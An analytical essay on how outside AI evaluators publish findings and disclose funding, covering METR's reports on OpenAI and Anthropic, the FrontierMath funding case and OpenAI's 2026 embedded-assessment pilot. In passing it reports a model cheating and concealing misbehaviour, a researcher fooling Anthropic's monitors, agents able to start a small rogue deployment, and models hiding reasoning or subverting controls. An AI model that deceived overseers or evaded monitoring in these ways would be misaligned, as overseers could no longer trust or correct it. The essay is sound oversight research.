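Testers have the least control over publication when they agree to report privately. The developer receives the findings and decides whether anyone else sees them. AVERI's unpaid audit of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ended with a private report. Epoch AI, which charges its clients, prefers public results but makes exceptions.

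If the developer summarizes the work in its system card, readers at least learn that the testing happened, but the developer chooses the wording and what to leave out. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 covers work by METR, which refuses payment, and Irregular, a commercial tester. OpenAI had final control over how both were described.

A tester has more control if it writes its own report, even if the developer must approve it. OpenAI's contract excerpts require testers to get written approval before publishing. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, so a clause like this can bind them whether or not they accept the money.

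Under stronger terms, the developer may redact confidential material but can't veto the whole report or rewrite its conclusions. METR has published unpaid work about Anthropic on these terms, and OpenAI's 2026 pilot also includes redaction rights. A developer and a tester can agree to the same redaction clause whether or not the tester is paid.

Under the strongest terms, the tester can publish what it likes. METR had this freedom when it evaluated DeepSeek's models, because it needed nothing from the company. A paying client can also grant this freedom, and Epoch prefers clients who do.

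There is less evidence about paid work because few of the contracts are public. But the price and the publication clause are separate terms, and the two sides can combine them however they like. They may still trade one for the other, as when a client offers more money for secrecy.

Unfavorable findings are sometimes published even when outside testers have weak publication rights. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 included Apollo's advice against deploying an early snapshot of the model.

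### OpenAI's approval of METR's reports

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, after OpenAI had reviewed it. In an online comment, METR's Lucas Sato listed what METR had removed from the public version:

- details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist"
- some of the longer extracts from the model's written reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on August 1, six days before publication.

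Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought such a review was reasonable for a public report that METR hadn't intended as formal oversight.

The checklist matters because it covers questions that METR can't answer by testing and needs the developer to answer. If a developer had trained a model to hide its reasoning, for example, METR's tests could be misleading. METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers in its November 2025 report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI stated that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them.

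Sato could therefore be right that the cuts to the GPT-5 report didn't change its conclusions, but the cuts also kept readers from seeing exactly what OpenAI had promised, which they would have needed to check those conclusions.

METR explained the approval process most fully in a footnote to the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report's text. METR had an informal understanding that the reviewers would look for confidential information and not judge its conclusions about risk. METR made no changes it considered problematic, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned the public against treating the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

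The difference between the informal understanding and the legal right would matter most if METR reached an alarming conclusion shortly before a launch. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 14, 2025, and published the report on November 19, the day OpenAI released the model. That left five days to settle any dispute, though there was probably little to dispute because METR had found that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement.

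METR worked under the same approval requirement when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. This time OpenAI approved some unflattering material, including METR's statements that the model cheated at a record rate and concealed misbehavior. This is real evidence that OpenAI tolerates some criticism, but METR's overall conclusion was again fairly reassuring, so nobody outside OpenAI knows what the company would do if a tester concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

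### How the Frontier Risk Report worked

METR had already obtained better terms from OpenAI and three other companies for its study of the AI agents they used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out in May after five steps:

1. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI opened their internal models to METR, including the raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.
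2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. It could ask METR to remove or anonymize the rest.
4. METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve.
5. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy. It then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

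The companies controlled the evidence about themselves but left the conclusions to METR. This is much better than requiring company approval for the whole text, but a company can still weaken a conclusion by withholding the facts that would persuade a skeptical reader.

The companies did allow some awkward facts to be published. METR told its donors that the report drew on incidents companies had privately disclosed to it. The report also covered a three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring systems by a METR researcher, who disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempts almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

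### Leaving without anyone knowing

A company could leave the project silently and for any reason until it approved the release of some non-public information. METR wrote the private reports before it asked for this approval, so a company could apparently read METR's assessment of it before deciding whether to stay.

If companies can leave after reading their private reports, the published results can mislead the public even if every sentence in the final report is true. Suppose 20% of the companies that join have a serious weakness in their monitoring. Half of these leave after reading their private reports, and 10% of the others leave for unrelated reasons. Only about 12% of the remaining companies have the weakness, so the industry looks safer than it is.

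Readers would learn a lot if METR could name the companies that had left. With the same invented numbers, a company on that list would have a 56% chance of having the weakness, and readers would suspect even a company that left because its lawyers were slow. This helps explain why a company would want to leave quietly.

Readers can't tell from METR's report whether a fifth company started the process and left. If a company with worse problems did leave, METR's warning that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment would still stand. METR's other main conclusion, which was more reassuring, was that the agents couldn't have made such a deployment highly robust. Readers can't safely extend this conclusion to companies outside the four in the report.

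The option to leave could also influence the report even if no company used it. A company that can leave without penalty is in a strong position when it objects to a disclosure, because METR would rather omit a detail than lose a participant.

METR said that its work depends on good working relationships with companies, and that this was one reason it allowed silent exit, which let a company withdraw without public disclosure. The process had no precedent, and the companies couldn't know what METR would find. Some would probably have refused to join if leaving meant public embarrassment. Accepting some possible bias in return for four companies' cooperation seems reasonable for a first attempt. In a later round, METR could end the silent exit option before the companies see their private reports. They could then withdraw silently over legal or practical problems, but not because they disliked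 the findings.

METR's concern for its relationships with the companies also affected smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR listed these choices among the effects of its relationships, which makes them unusually direct evidence that depending on companies for access can soften a report even when the evaluator isn't paid, though a careful editor might well have cut the unflattering claims anyway. METR said it stood by its conclusions regardless.

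### Anthropic's redactions

METR's work with Anthropic developed partly from reviewing the company's risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, covering Anthropic's redactions as well as its argument. Anthropic had shown METR five passages that it removed from the public version and had answered more than two dozen questions.

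A reviewer who has seen both the full and published versions of a report can tell the public whether the missing passages matter, and can criticize the report's argument using evidence the public doesn't have. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, among other things, that Anthropic's survey of how its staff used its models had too small a sample, and questions that were not detailed enough, to reveal much about overall risk. METR had seen the unpublished list of questions and details of how Anthropic followed up with participants.

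METR's assessment of research acceleration, published on November 5, 2026, was a much larger project. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used for data analysis. Lorica pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR still didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

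Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information, and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of its best evidence. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

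Readers can still examine some of the numbers. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reported METR's estimate that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an error range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Outside statisticians can dispute these figures but can't weigh them against what Anthropic removed.

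METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. The public has only METR's reading, which is harder to rely on because another team of experts might have interpreted the same evidence differently.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, had made a related argument in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardized safety claims that an outsider could simply verify. She concluded that the field can't develop safety standards while it relies on judgments that nobody else can inspect. On this view, an expert's verdict is of limited use without the evidence behind it, even if the expert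 is independent.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other AI developers progress faster. That is a legitimate safety concern if faster progress is dangerous, but withholding the information also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed to the decision.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter dated December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that commercial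 sensitivity might justify keeping the material from the public but didn't prevent Anthropic from showing it to a parliamentary committee.

Byrne's proposal would help with verification only if the committee had experts who could judge the evidence. Even without such experts, METR and Anthropic would no longer be the only ones who had seen the evidence.

On the day it published the assessment, METR also criticized Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered that more likely too high than too low, but added that its overall acceleration might plausibly exceed two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one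 leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but the public wording suggested that Anthropic was safely below 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

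Anthropic could have redacted the private figures behind this criticism, but apparently chose not to. That makes its redactions look less like an attempt to suppress bad news and its explanation about competitors more believable. But Anthropic made each decision about what to release, and it could choose differently in the future.

METR refused payment for all of this work, but how much readers could see varied a great deal between reports. OpenAI could have blocked one report, while no company had the right to approve another. A reader who checked only whether METR was paid would have given both the same credit. A company can heavily filter a report without paying for it, or pay for one and let the tester publish everything.

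### What readers can infer from redactions

If a tester marks its redactions, readers know that evidence is missing and can ask why. They shouldn't assume that this evidence contradicts the conclusion, since the tester saw it before reaching one. But they can't check the conclusion themselves, so they should treat it as expert testimony.

Readers learn little from the number of redactions, because five missing passages could be five product names or the whole basis of an argument. A statement of how important the missing material is helps them more.

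Unmarked redactions make a report harder to interpret. METR mentioned redactions in the *Frontier Risk Report* only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgment. It also said that companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that these removals were not marked. Companies may therefore have cut material from pages that show no redactions, but METR did not consider that material crucial.

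Whether silence is informative depends on whether the tester was free to speak:

| What the tester discloses | What a reader can infer | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The developer removed important evidence | The conclusion rests partly on the tester's word | Whether other experts would read the evidence the same way |
| Nothing important to the conclusions is missing | The tester considered any cuts minor | How much the developer cut, and whether a reader would agree that it was minor |
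| Nothing, though the tester had the right to disclose redactions | The tester probably saw no serious problem | Whether it kept quiet to protect the relationship |
| Nothing, and its rights are unknown | Almost nothing | Whether the report is complete or heavily cut |

System card summaries usually belong in the last row. The developer is writing its own document, so it can leave out half of a tester's findings without having to say so.

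Readers can't count on a tester's staff to fill such gaps informally. METR has six levels of confidentiality and gives new employees mock interviews to practice handling sensitive questions. In its policy, METR tells staff not to comment on AI developers based on non-public information. It also warns them against confirming that they don't have access to something, because a listener could work out the rest by elimination. These precautions are sensible for an organization that handles other companies' secrets, but they mean that a reader who asked METR's staff whether a company had dropped out of the *Frontier Risk Report* would probably get no answer.

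## Disclosing who paid: the FrontierMath case

Readers can allow for a fee only if they know about it. In the best-known case of late disclosure in AI testing, Epoch AI built a mathematics benchmark with OpenAI's money, and OpenAI used the benchmark to promote a new model before most people knew about the funding.

The FrontierMath benchmark consists of several hundred problems, which Epoch keeps secret so that models can't learn the answers in training. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest can take weeks. The model submits a short program that produces its answer, which is marked right or wrong.

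### How the funding came out

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch approached several possible funders for the full version, then agreed terms with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. They signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to email each other about the problems or write them up in online editors.

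Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. Its contract required OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, which Epoch had requested but received only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on December 20. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI said that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. The same day, Epoch released a new version of its paper that thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark." Epoch later acknowledged that it had not explained then who owned the problems or who could see them.

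Those details emerged in January 2025, after a contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. The contractor wrote that many contributors hadn't known about the funding, even after the o3 announcement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in a reply and said the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the problems.

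In a fuller statement later that month, Epoch described a narrower restriction. It could have told every contributor that an AI company was paying, as long as it didn't name the company, and it had told some of them. The contract therefore explains why OpenAI wasn't named publicly, but not why many of the mathematicians were told nothing about the funding. Besiroglu accepted blame for both, writing that Epoch should have negotiated harder and refused any deal that prevented it from telling contributors who was paying.

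The statement also said that OpenAI had bought ownership of the problems and access to both the problems and their solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the material.

He also mentioned a holdout set, problems kept back so that Epoch could check OpenAI's scores on material the company hadn't seen. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing this set, so Epoch had no finished set to check o3's score with when OpenAI announced it. According to Epoch's statement, the set would contain 50 problems, and OpenAI would see the questions but not the solutions.

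Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly without waiting to be asked.

### Payment, secrecy and access

Critics objected to the payment, the secrecy and OpenAI's access to the test, often all at once. One commenter on the LessWrong post was more precise than most, objecting only to the payment and access being hidden. The access is the greater concern for anyone deciding how far to trust the score.

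Epoch had little opportunity to favor OpenAI in return for payment, because a program checks each FrontierMath answer. A paid evaluator might have more room to soften its conclusions in a report on whether a model schemes. Epoch could in principle have chosen problems that suited OpenAI's models, but no evidence has emerged that it did.

Secrecy didn't change any of o3's answers either. But it misled people about what kind of evidence the score was, because a reader who believed that only Epoch had the problems would have taken 25.2% as an outsider's measurement. It also wronged some contributors. Commenters suggested that some mathematicians had hoped to help warn the world about dangerous AI, and would not have written problems that a developer could use to improve its models. This complaint is serious, but it is about consent rather than the accuracy of the score.

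OpenAI's access could affect the score. A model trained on the solutions can memorize them. A developer that keeps its promise not to train on them can still run the benchmark on many small experimental models and keep whichever methods score best. Several commenters considered this the more valuable use, because it provides guidance throughout development instead of one score at the end. Besiroglu's account of the verbal promise mentioned only training. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would reassure anyone, since outsiders couldn't check it and developers often train on test questions without noticing.

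Fortune (2025) reported on January 21 that OpenAI had not yet answered a question about whether it used the problems to train o3. OpenAI has since denied training o1 or o3 on FrontierMath data or using the data to guide their development.

Access also let OpenAI run the test itself, with its own settings, and announce the result before anyone could check it. When Epoch tested o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. OpenAI reported that its smaller o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems with a programming tool, while Epoch's test gave 11%, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*.

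These gaps don't show that OpenAI cheated. It tested a prerelease version of o3 in December, and FrontierMath had changed by April. For o3-mini, Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better software around the model, given it more computing power, or tested it on a different set of problems. But Epoch said it lacked "full insight into their methods", as did everyone else outside OpenAI. OpenAI measured the 25.2% itself, using a test written by an outside group.

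The gaps also count slightly in Epoch's favor, because it published a score less than half the one OpenAI had advertised, even though OpenAI had paid it.

### Testing whether access helped

The economist Paul Romer considered the planned holdout set worthless. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he pointed out that if Epoch could find mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, OpenAI could hire others to do the same. He compared OpenAI to a rich student who gets the exam questions early and has plenty of help preparing the answers, an advantage other developers did not have.

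Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment of o3, but Epoch published one three months later. His objection to the holdout set was sound, however, and Epoch's later arrangements partly meet it. For Tier 4, a harder set of problems that OpenAI also commissioned, Epoch withheld from OpenAI both the questions and the answers for 20 of the 48 private problems.

The holdout sets make it possible to look for signs that access helped. If OpenAI's models had memorized solutions, they should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* provides the figures for GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model from 2026:

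| Problems | What OpenAI can see | Number | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | Questions and solutions | 237 | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3, held out | Questions only | 53 | 42% |
| Tier 4 | Questions and solutions | 28 | 25% |
| Tier 4, held out | Neither | 20 | 55% |

The model did better on the familiar problems in the easier tiers and worse on them in Tier 4, but Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, showed the same pattern in Tier 4. It solved eight problems over two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of them came from the 20 that OpenAI had never seen.

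These results suggest that memorized answers did not inflate scores in Tier 4. They are less informative about the easier tiers, where only 53 problems were held out and chance alone could produce a gap of about 15 percentage points. The figures for those tiers are consistent with anything from a slight disadvantage to an advantage of about 25 points. The comparison also cannot show whether OpenAI used the benchmark to choose its training methods, because better methods would raise scores on the held-out problems too.

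The benchmark also had errors unrelated to its funding. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On June 12, Epoch released the corrected version, described in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. It had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the benchmark. Models got no credit for right answers when the answer key was wrong, so many earlier scores were probably too low. These errors matter more for interpreting a 2025 FrontierMath score than any demonstrated effect of OpenAI's money.

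Anthropic's Fable 5 led the corrected benchmark when it came out, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so OpenAI's access evidently didn't guarantee it first place.

### OpenAI as a continuing client

Epoch's public list of paid work now includes two more FrontierMath projects for OpenAI, both dated 2026. One is a "FrontierMath Data Audit", presumably connected with the corrections. The other concerns FrontierMath: Open Problems, a separate benchmark of questions that no mathematician has yet answered. Epoch gives no prices for these projects or its other work for developers. One commenter on the LessWrong post used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that the original benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million, but assumed about 1,000 problems, more than three times the number OpenAI commissioned.

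The terms for Open Problems are quite different from those of the 2024 deal. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch alone owns the benchmark and that anyone can buy access to the verifiers, the programs that check whether a proposed solution works. Epoch names the customer, and at the launch in July 2026 OpenAI was the only one. A buyer still has an advantage because it can try as many solutions as it likes, but it can't memorize an answer that nobody has found.

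OpenAI still advertises its results on the older benchmark. *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4. If that score covers the whole tier, the model must have solved nearly all the held-out problems, and leaked solutions can't explain its success. The score is much weaker evidence if it covers only the problems OpenAI can see.

### What a survey of funders can find

The 2026 study *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* looked for similar ties beyond FrontierMath, tracing every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organization behind it and to that organization's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, leaving roughly 166 from outside. The same outside testers appeared repeatedly in different developers' system cards, and some had funding from developers they help evaluate. The testers' money came from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources,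 a concentration unlikely to arise by chance alone.

The study can count only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose. Someone using the same method in early December 2024 would have found no OpenAI funding for FrontierMath, because Epoch's contract kept the company's name out of the public documents. The study's count of developer-funded testers is therefore a minimum. A tester with no recorded funding from a developer may have refused such money or accepted it without disclosing it.

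The 68% is a share of the evaluations that developers chose to cite, so it leaves out any outside test that a system card omits. It also gives every evaluation equal weight, so an automated benchmark that runs overnight counts as much as several weeks of expert red teaming.

### How disclosure can backfire

Fuller disclosure would make such surveys more accurate, but it wouldn't necessarily make the testers' findings less biased. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, 2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar and earned more for accuracy. They relied on advisers who had better information about the jar. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was too high. Only some of the second group had to disclose their incentive.

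Advisers who disclosed the conflict exaggerated more than those who kept it hidden. The estimators discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. As a result, disclosure increased the advisers' earnings and reduced those of the estimators, whom it was meant to protect.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. An adviser may raise a figure to compensate for the discount they expect the listener to apply, or may feel freer to exaggerate once the listener has been warned. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, describe later experiments that strongly support the second explanation. Participants judged biased advice less unethical if a disclosure came first. The evidence for the first explanation was mixed, because a smaller group of advisers toned down their advice after disclosing.

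Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. In another experiment, advisers stood to gain if people chose the worse of two gambles. When advisers recommended it, 52% of people took the advice if the interest was undisclosed and 81% if it was disclosed, although disclosure made them trust the advice less. After the disclosure, refusing felt like accusing the adviser. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the interest or when people could decide in private.

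Someone reading a system card at home feels little of that pressure. AI testers also have reputations to protect, unlike the advisers in the coin-jar experiment. A more plausible danger is that a tester, having printed "funded by OpenAI" at the top of its report, could feel that it has dealt with the conflict and worry less about the wording of its conclusions. Nobody appears to have tested this on AI evaluators.

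Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to consider, and they report in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that competition can make disclosure less necessary. Advisers who compete for clients have reason to be honest with them. But a paid AI tester's client is the developer, not the public that relies on the report, so competition for clients may encourage leniency instead.

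Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, lists three conditions for disclosure to work. People must be able to estimate how much the conflict influenced the advice, they must be able to correct for that influence, and the disclosure itself must do no harm that they fail to correct. Saying only that OpenAI funded FrontierMath does not meet the first condition, because nobody knows how many percentage points to subtract for a sponsor. Saying that OpenAI has the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems is much more useful, because a reader can compare scores on those problems with scores on the other 53.

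A second opinion can also help. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave biased advice less weight when they received unbiased advice at the same time, with both clearly labeled and the bias easy to see. OpenAI and Epoch published their o3 scores four months apart. Publishing them side by side would have shown readers how much the score depended on who ran the test.

Disclosure often helps more by changing the behavior of those who must disclose than by informing their audience. Epoch's conduct fits this pattern. After the criticism, it kept some Tier 4 problems entirely private, began listing its industry clients, and retained ownership of its next benchmark. Earlier disclosure would also have let the mathematicians consider who was paying when they decided whether to take part.

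### What to put in a payment statement

*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist for evaluation reports, drawn from 28 earlier works. It covers the evaluator's identity, the scope and methods of the work, access to resources, the integrity of the process and how others reviewed it. A statement about payment can be much shorter, but it needs more than the payer's name:

- who paid, what they paid for, and roughly what share of the tester's income the payment represents
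- whether the amount depended on the findings, and whether the two sides expect to do more business
- any free tokens, product sales or shareholdings that connect them
- who owns the test, and which questions and answers the payer can see
- what the payer has promised about using them, and whether the promise is in writing
- what the payer could block, delete or keep secret, including the payment itself.

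By late January 2025, Epoch had made enough public to fill in much of a statement for FrontierMath:

OpenAI paid for 300 FrontierMath problems and owns them. It can read all the questions and will have the solutions to all but 50. Other developers need OpenAI's permission to see either. OpenAI has verbally promised not to train on them. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to name OpenAI publicly. OpenAI has since commissioned more problems.

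This still leaves out the price, its share of Epoch's income, whether the payment depended on any findings, and any free tokens, product sales or shareholdings that connected the two organizations. The statement should also appear wherever the score does, because people who see a score in a chart seldom look up the benchmark's funding page. Our World in Data, which republishes FrontierMath results, notes alongside the data that OpenAI funded the benchmark and that OpenAI's models are among those tested.

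## One company, four outside assessors: OpenAI's 2026 pilot

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot in which it agreed to let four organizations, funded in different ways, work inside the company at about the same time. The pilot allows a closer comparison of outside testers than is possible when they work at different developers in different years. Apollo Research normally charges developers, METR refuses their money, and Transluce took none for this work. Goodfire is a commercial company that studies what happens inside AI models.

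### The September pledges

The pilot grew out of the Hugging Face attack. In August, OpenAI let outsiders into its offices to investigate how its agents had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research worked there for a total of six days. They state at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

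Anthropic then pledged to bring in independent evaluators and give them the access of an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on September 12, according to Mowshowitz. He called it "employee-like access", which has no settled meaning because employees' access varies. Someone who works on the ChatGPT app presumably can't open the records of a secret training run. But most people probably took him to mean that an evaluator, like a safety researcher on the staff, could follow a lead without asking permission at each step.

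Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas that it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Among other things, OpenAI asked for time to fix any problems the assessors found before the findings were published. Computer security researchers follow a similar custom when they discover a flaw, telling the manufacturer before the public so that attackers can't exploit it.

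Delaying publication makes sense if an assessor finds a hole in a company's defenses. The case for delay is weaker if the assessor finds that a model deceives people, because users could protect themselves if they knew. With a long delay, the public might not read about a dangerous model until after the company has replaced it.

Apollo Research published its own standard on September 29, arguing that meaningful outside testing requires "employee-equivalent access". One of its reasons was evaluation awareness, meaning that a model may recognize a test and behave differently than in ordinary use. An outsider who can only send the model questions has trouble detecting this.

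### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four assessors on November 16. Transluce had published its own terms three days earlier. The first assessments focus on models in training and in use inside OpenAI. They examine the models' alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developers intend) and the safeguards around them.

OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling its commitments under what Mowshowitz calls the White House Accord. He thought that was plausible, but noticed that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's September pledge, which was much stronger. He was glad that OpenAI had started the pilot voluntarily, and he approved of all four choices of assessor.

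OpenAI also published shared protocols for embedded assessments, covering disputes, conversations with employees, publication, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually stops assessors from going straight to work for a company they have assessed. This addresses a conflict of interest that a ban on fees doesn't, since an assessor whose employer takes no money may still hope for a job at OpenAI.

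The table compares the four arrangements. The entries on payment for Apollo and METR give their usual policies.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Usually charges a market rate | Takes no money from AI companies | None; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | Commercial company |
| Staff and length | Six people for four months | Two planned assessments, the second agreed provisionally | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Interpretability researchers working inside OpenAI |
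| Question | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | What misbehavior OpenAI missed in its largest reinforcement learning run; how well its monitoring works | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | What a model's internal activity reveals about faults in training |
| Who sets the question | Four claims fixed in advance | METR sets priorities within one training run | The agreement; Transluce can ask for more access | The work serves OpenAI's training and debugging |
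| Access | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and records; approved employees | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from the run | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Model internals, through Goodfire's platform |
| Audience and publication | Two public reports; OpenAI may redact confidential material | Shared protocol | A public report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models; a full version for a board committee | Mainly OpenAI's researchers; some findings published |
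| Conflicts of interest | Shared protocol; Apollo also excludes staff with a financial interest | Shared protocol; METR also discloses conflicts that remain | Shared protocol; OpenAI also screens and approves staff | Shared protocol |

### Apollo's four months

Six people working for four months comes to roughly 500 person-days. The Hugging Face investigation took at most 18 person-days, assuming all three investigators were there on all six days.

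Apollo's team is looking for subversion, in which a model secretly undermines the controls on itself or on its successors. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that OpenAI has asked it to assess, which amount to the following:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
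4. If a model reasoned its way toward subversion, people could detect the reasoning.

The claims support one another. A clean record of internal use is reassuring only if someone would have noticed an attempt, so the third claim depends partly on the fourth. The second has a similar weakness, because a model that recognizes a test can behave well until the test is over. Evidence about what training rewarded helps support the second claim because it doesn't depend on observing the model misbehave.

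For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, and records of how it had intervened in training. It also promised access to its monitoring systems, the behavior those systems had flagged, and researchers who could explain all this. These promises cover most of what Apollo had asked for in its proposal to assess whole training runs, but the words "selected" and "relevant" leave open which models and training data the assessors would get.

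Apollo plans two public reports, one on the incentives in training and the other on tests, internal use and whether subversion would be detectable. Each will give Apollo's methods and conclusions and list the questions it couldn't assess.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavorable. These are better terms than METR had in 2025, when OpenAI could legally block any conclusion that depended on non-public information.

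The rule limits OpenAI's reasons for redacting, but a redaction made for a legitimate reason can still benefit OpenAI. Suppose Apollo discovers that a set of training tasks rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. Those tasks are confidential regardless of what Apollo finds, so OpenAI could properly ask Apollo to redact them. Readers would then see an accusation without its best evidence. Apollo can respond by explaining how the redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

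Under a more unusual term, Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless it establishes the information independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation, an official statement confirming it.

Suppose a researcher tells Apollo's team about those same training tasks. Apollo can't publish this on the researcher's word. It can search the training records for the tasks, and if it finds them, it no longer needs the conversation as evidence. If the records aren't available, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

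There are good reasons for such a rule. One employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a formal statement commits the company in a way that an informal conversation doesn't. The rule also spares employees from having their remarks published.

But the rule lets OpenAI decline to confirm something true but embarrassing. Readers would learn that OpenAI had declined to attest to something, but not whether it did so because the information was wrong, impossible to confirm or damaging. The rule therefore restricts Apollo most when it has no other evidence, which is also when an employee's account is most valuable.

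Apollo Research calls its right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot.

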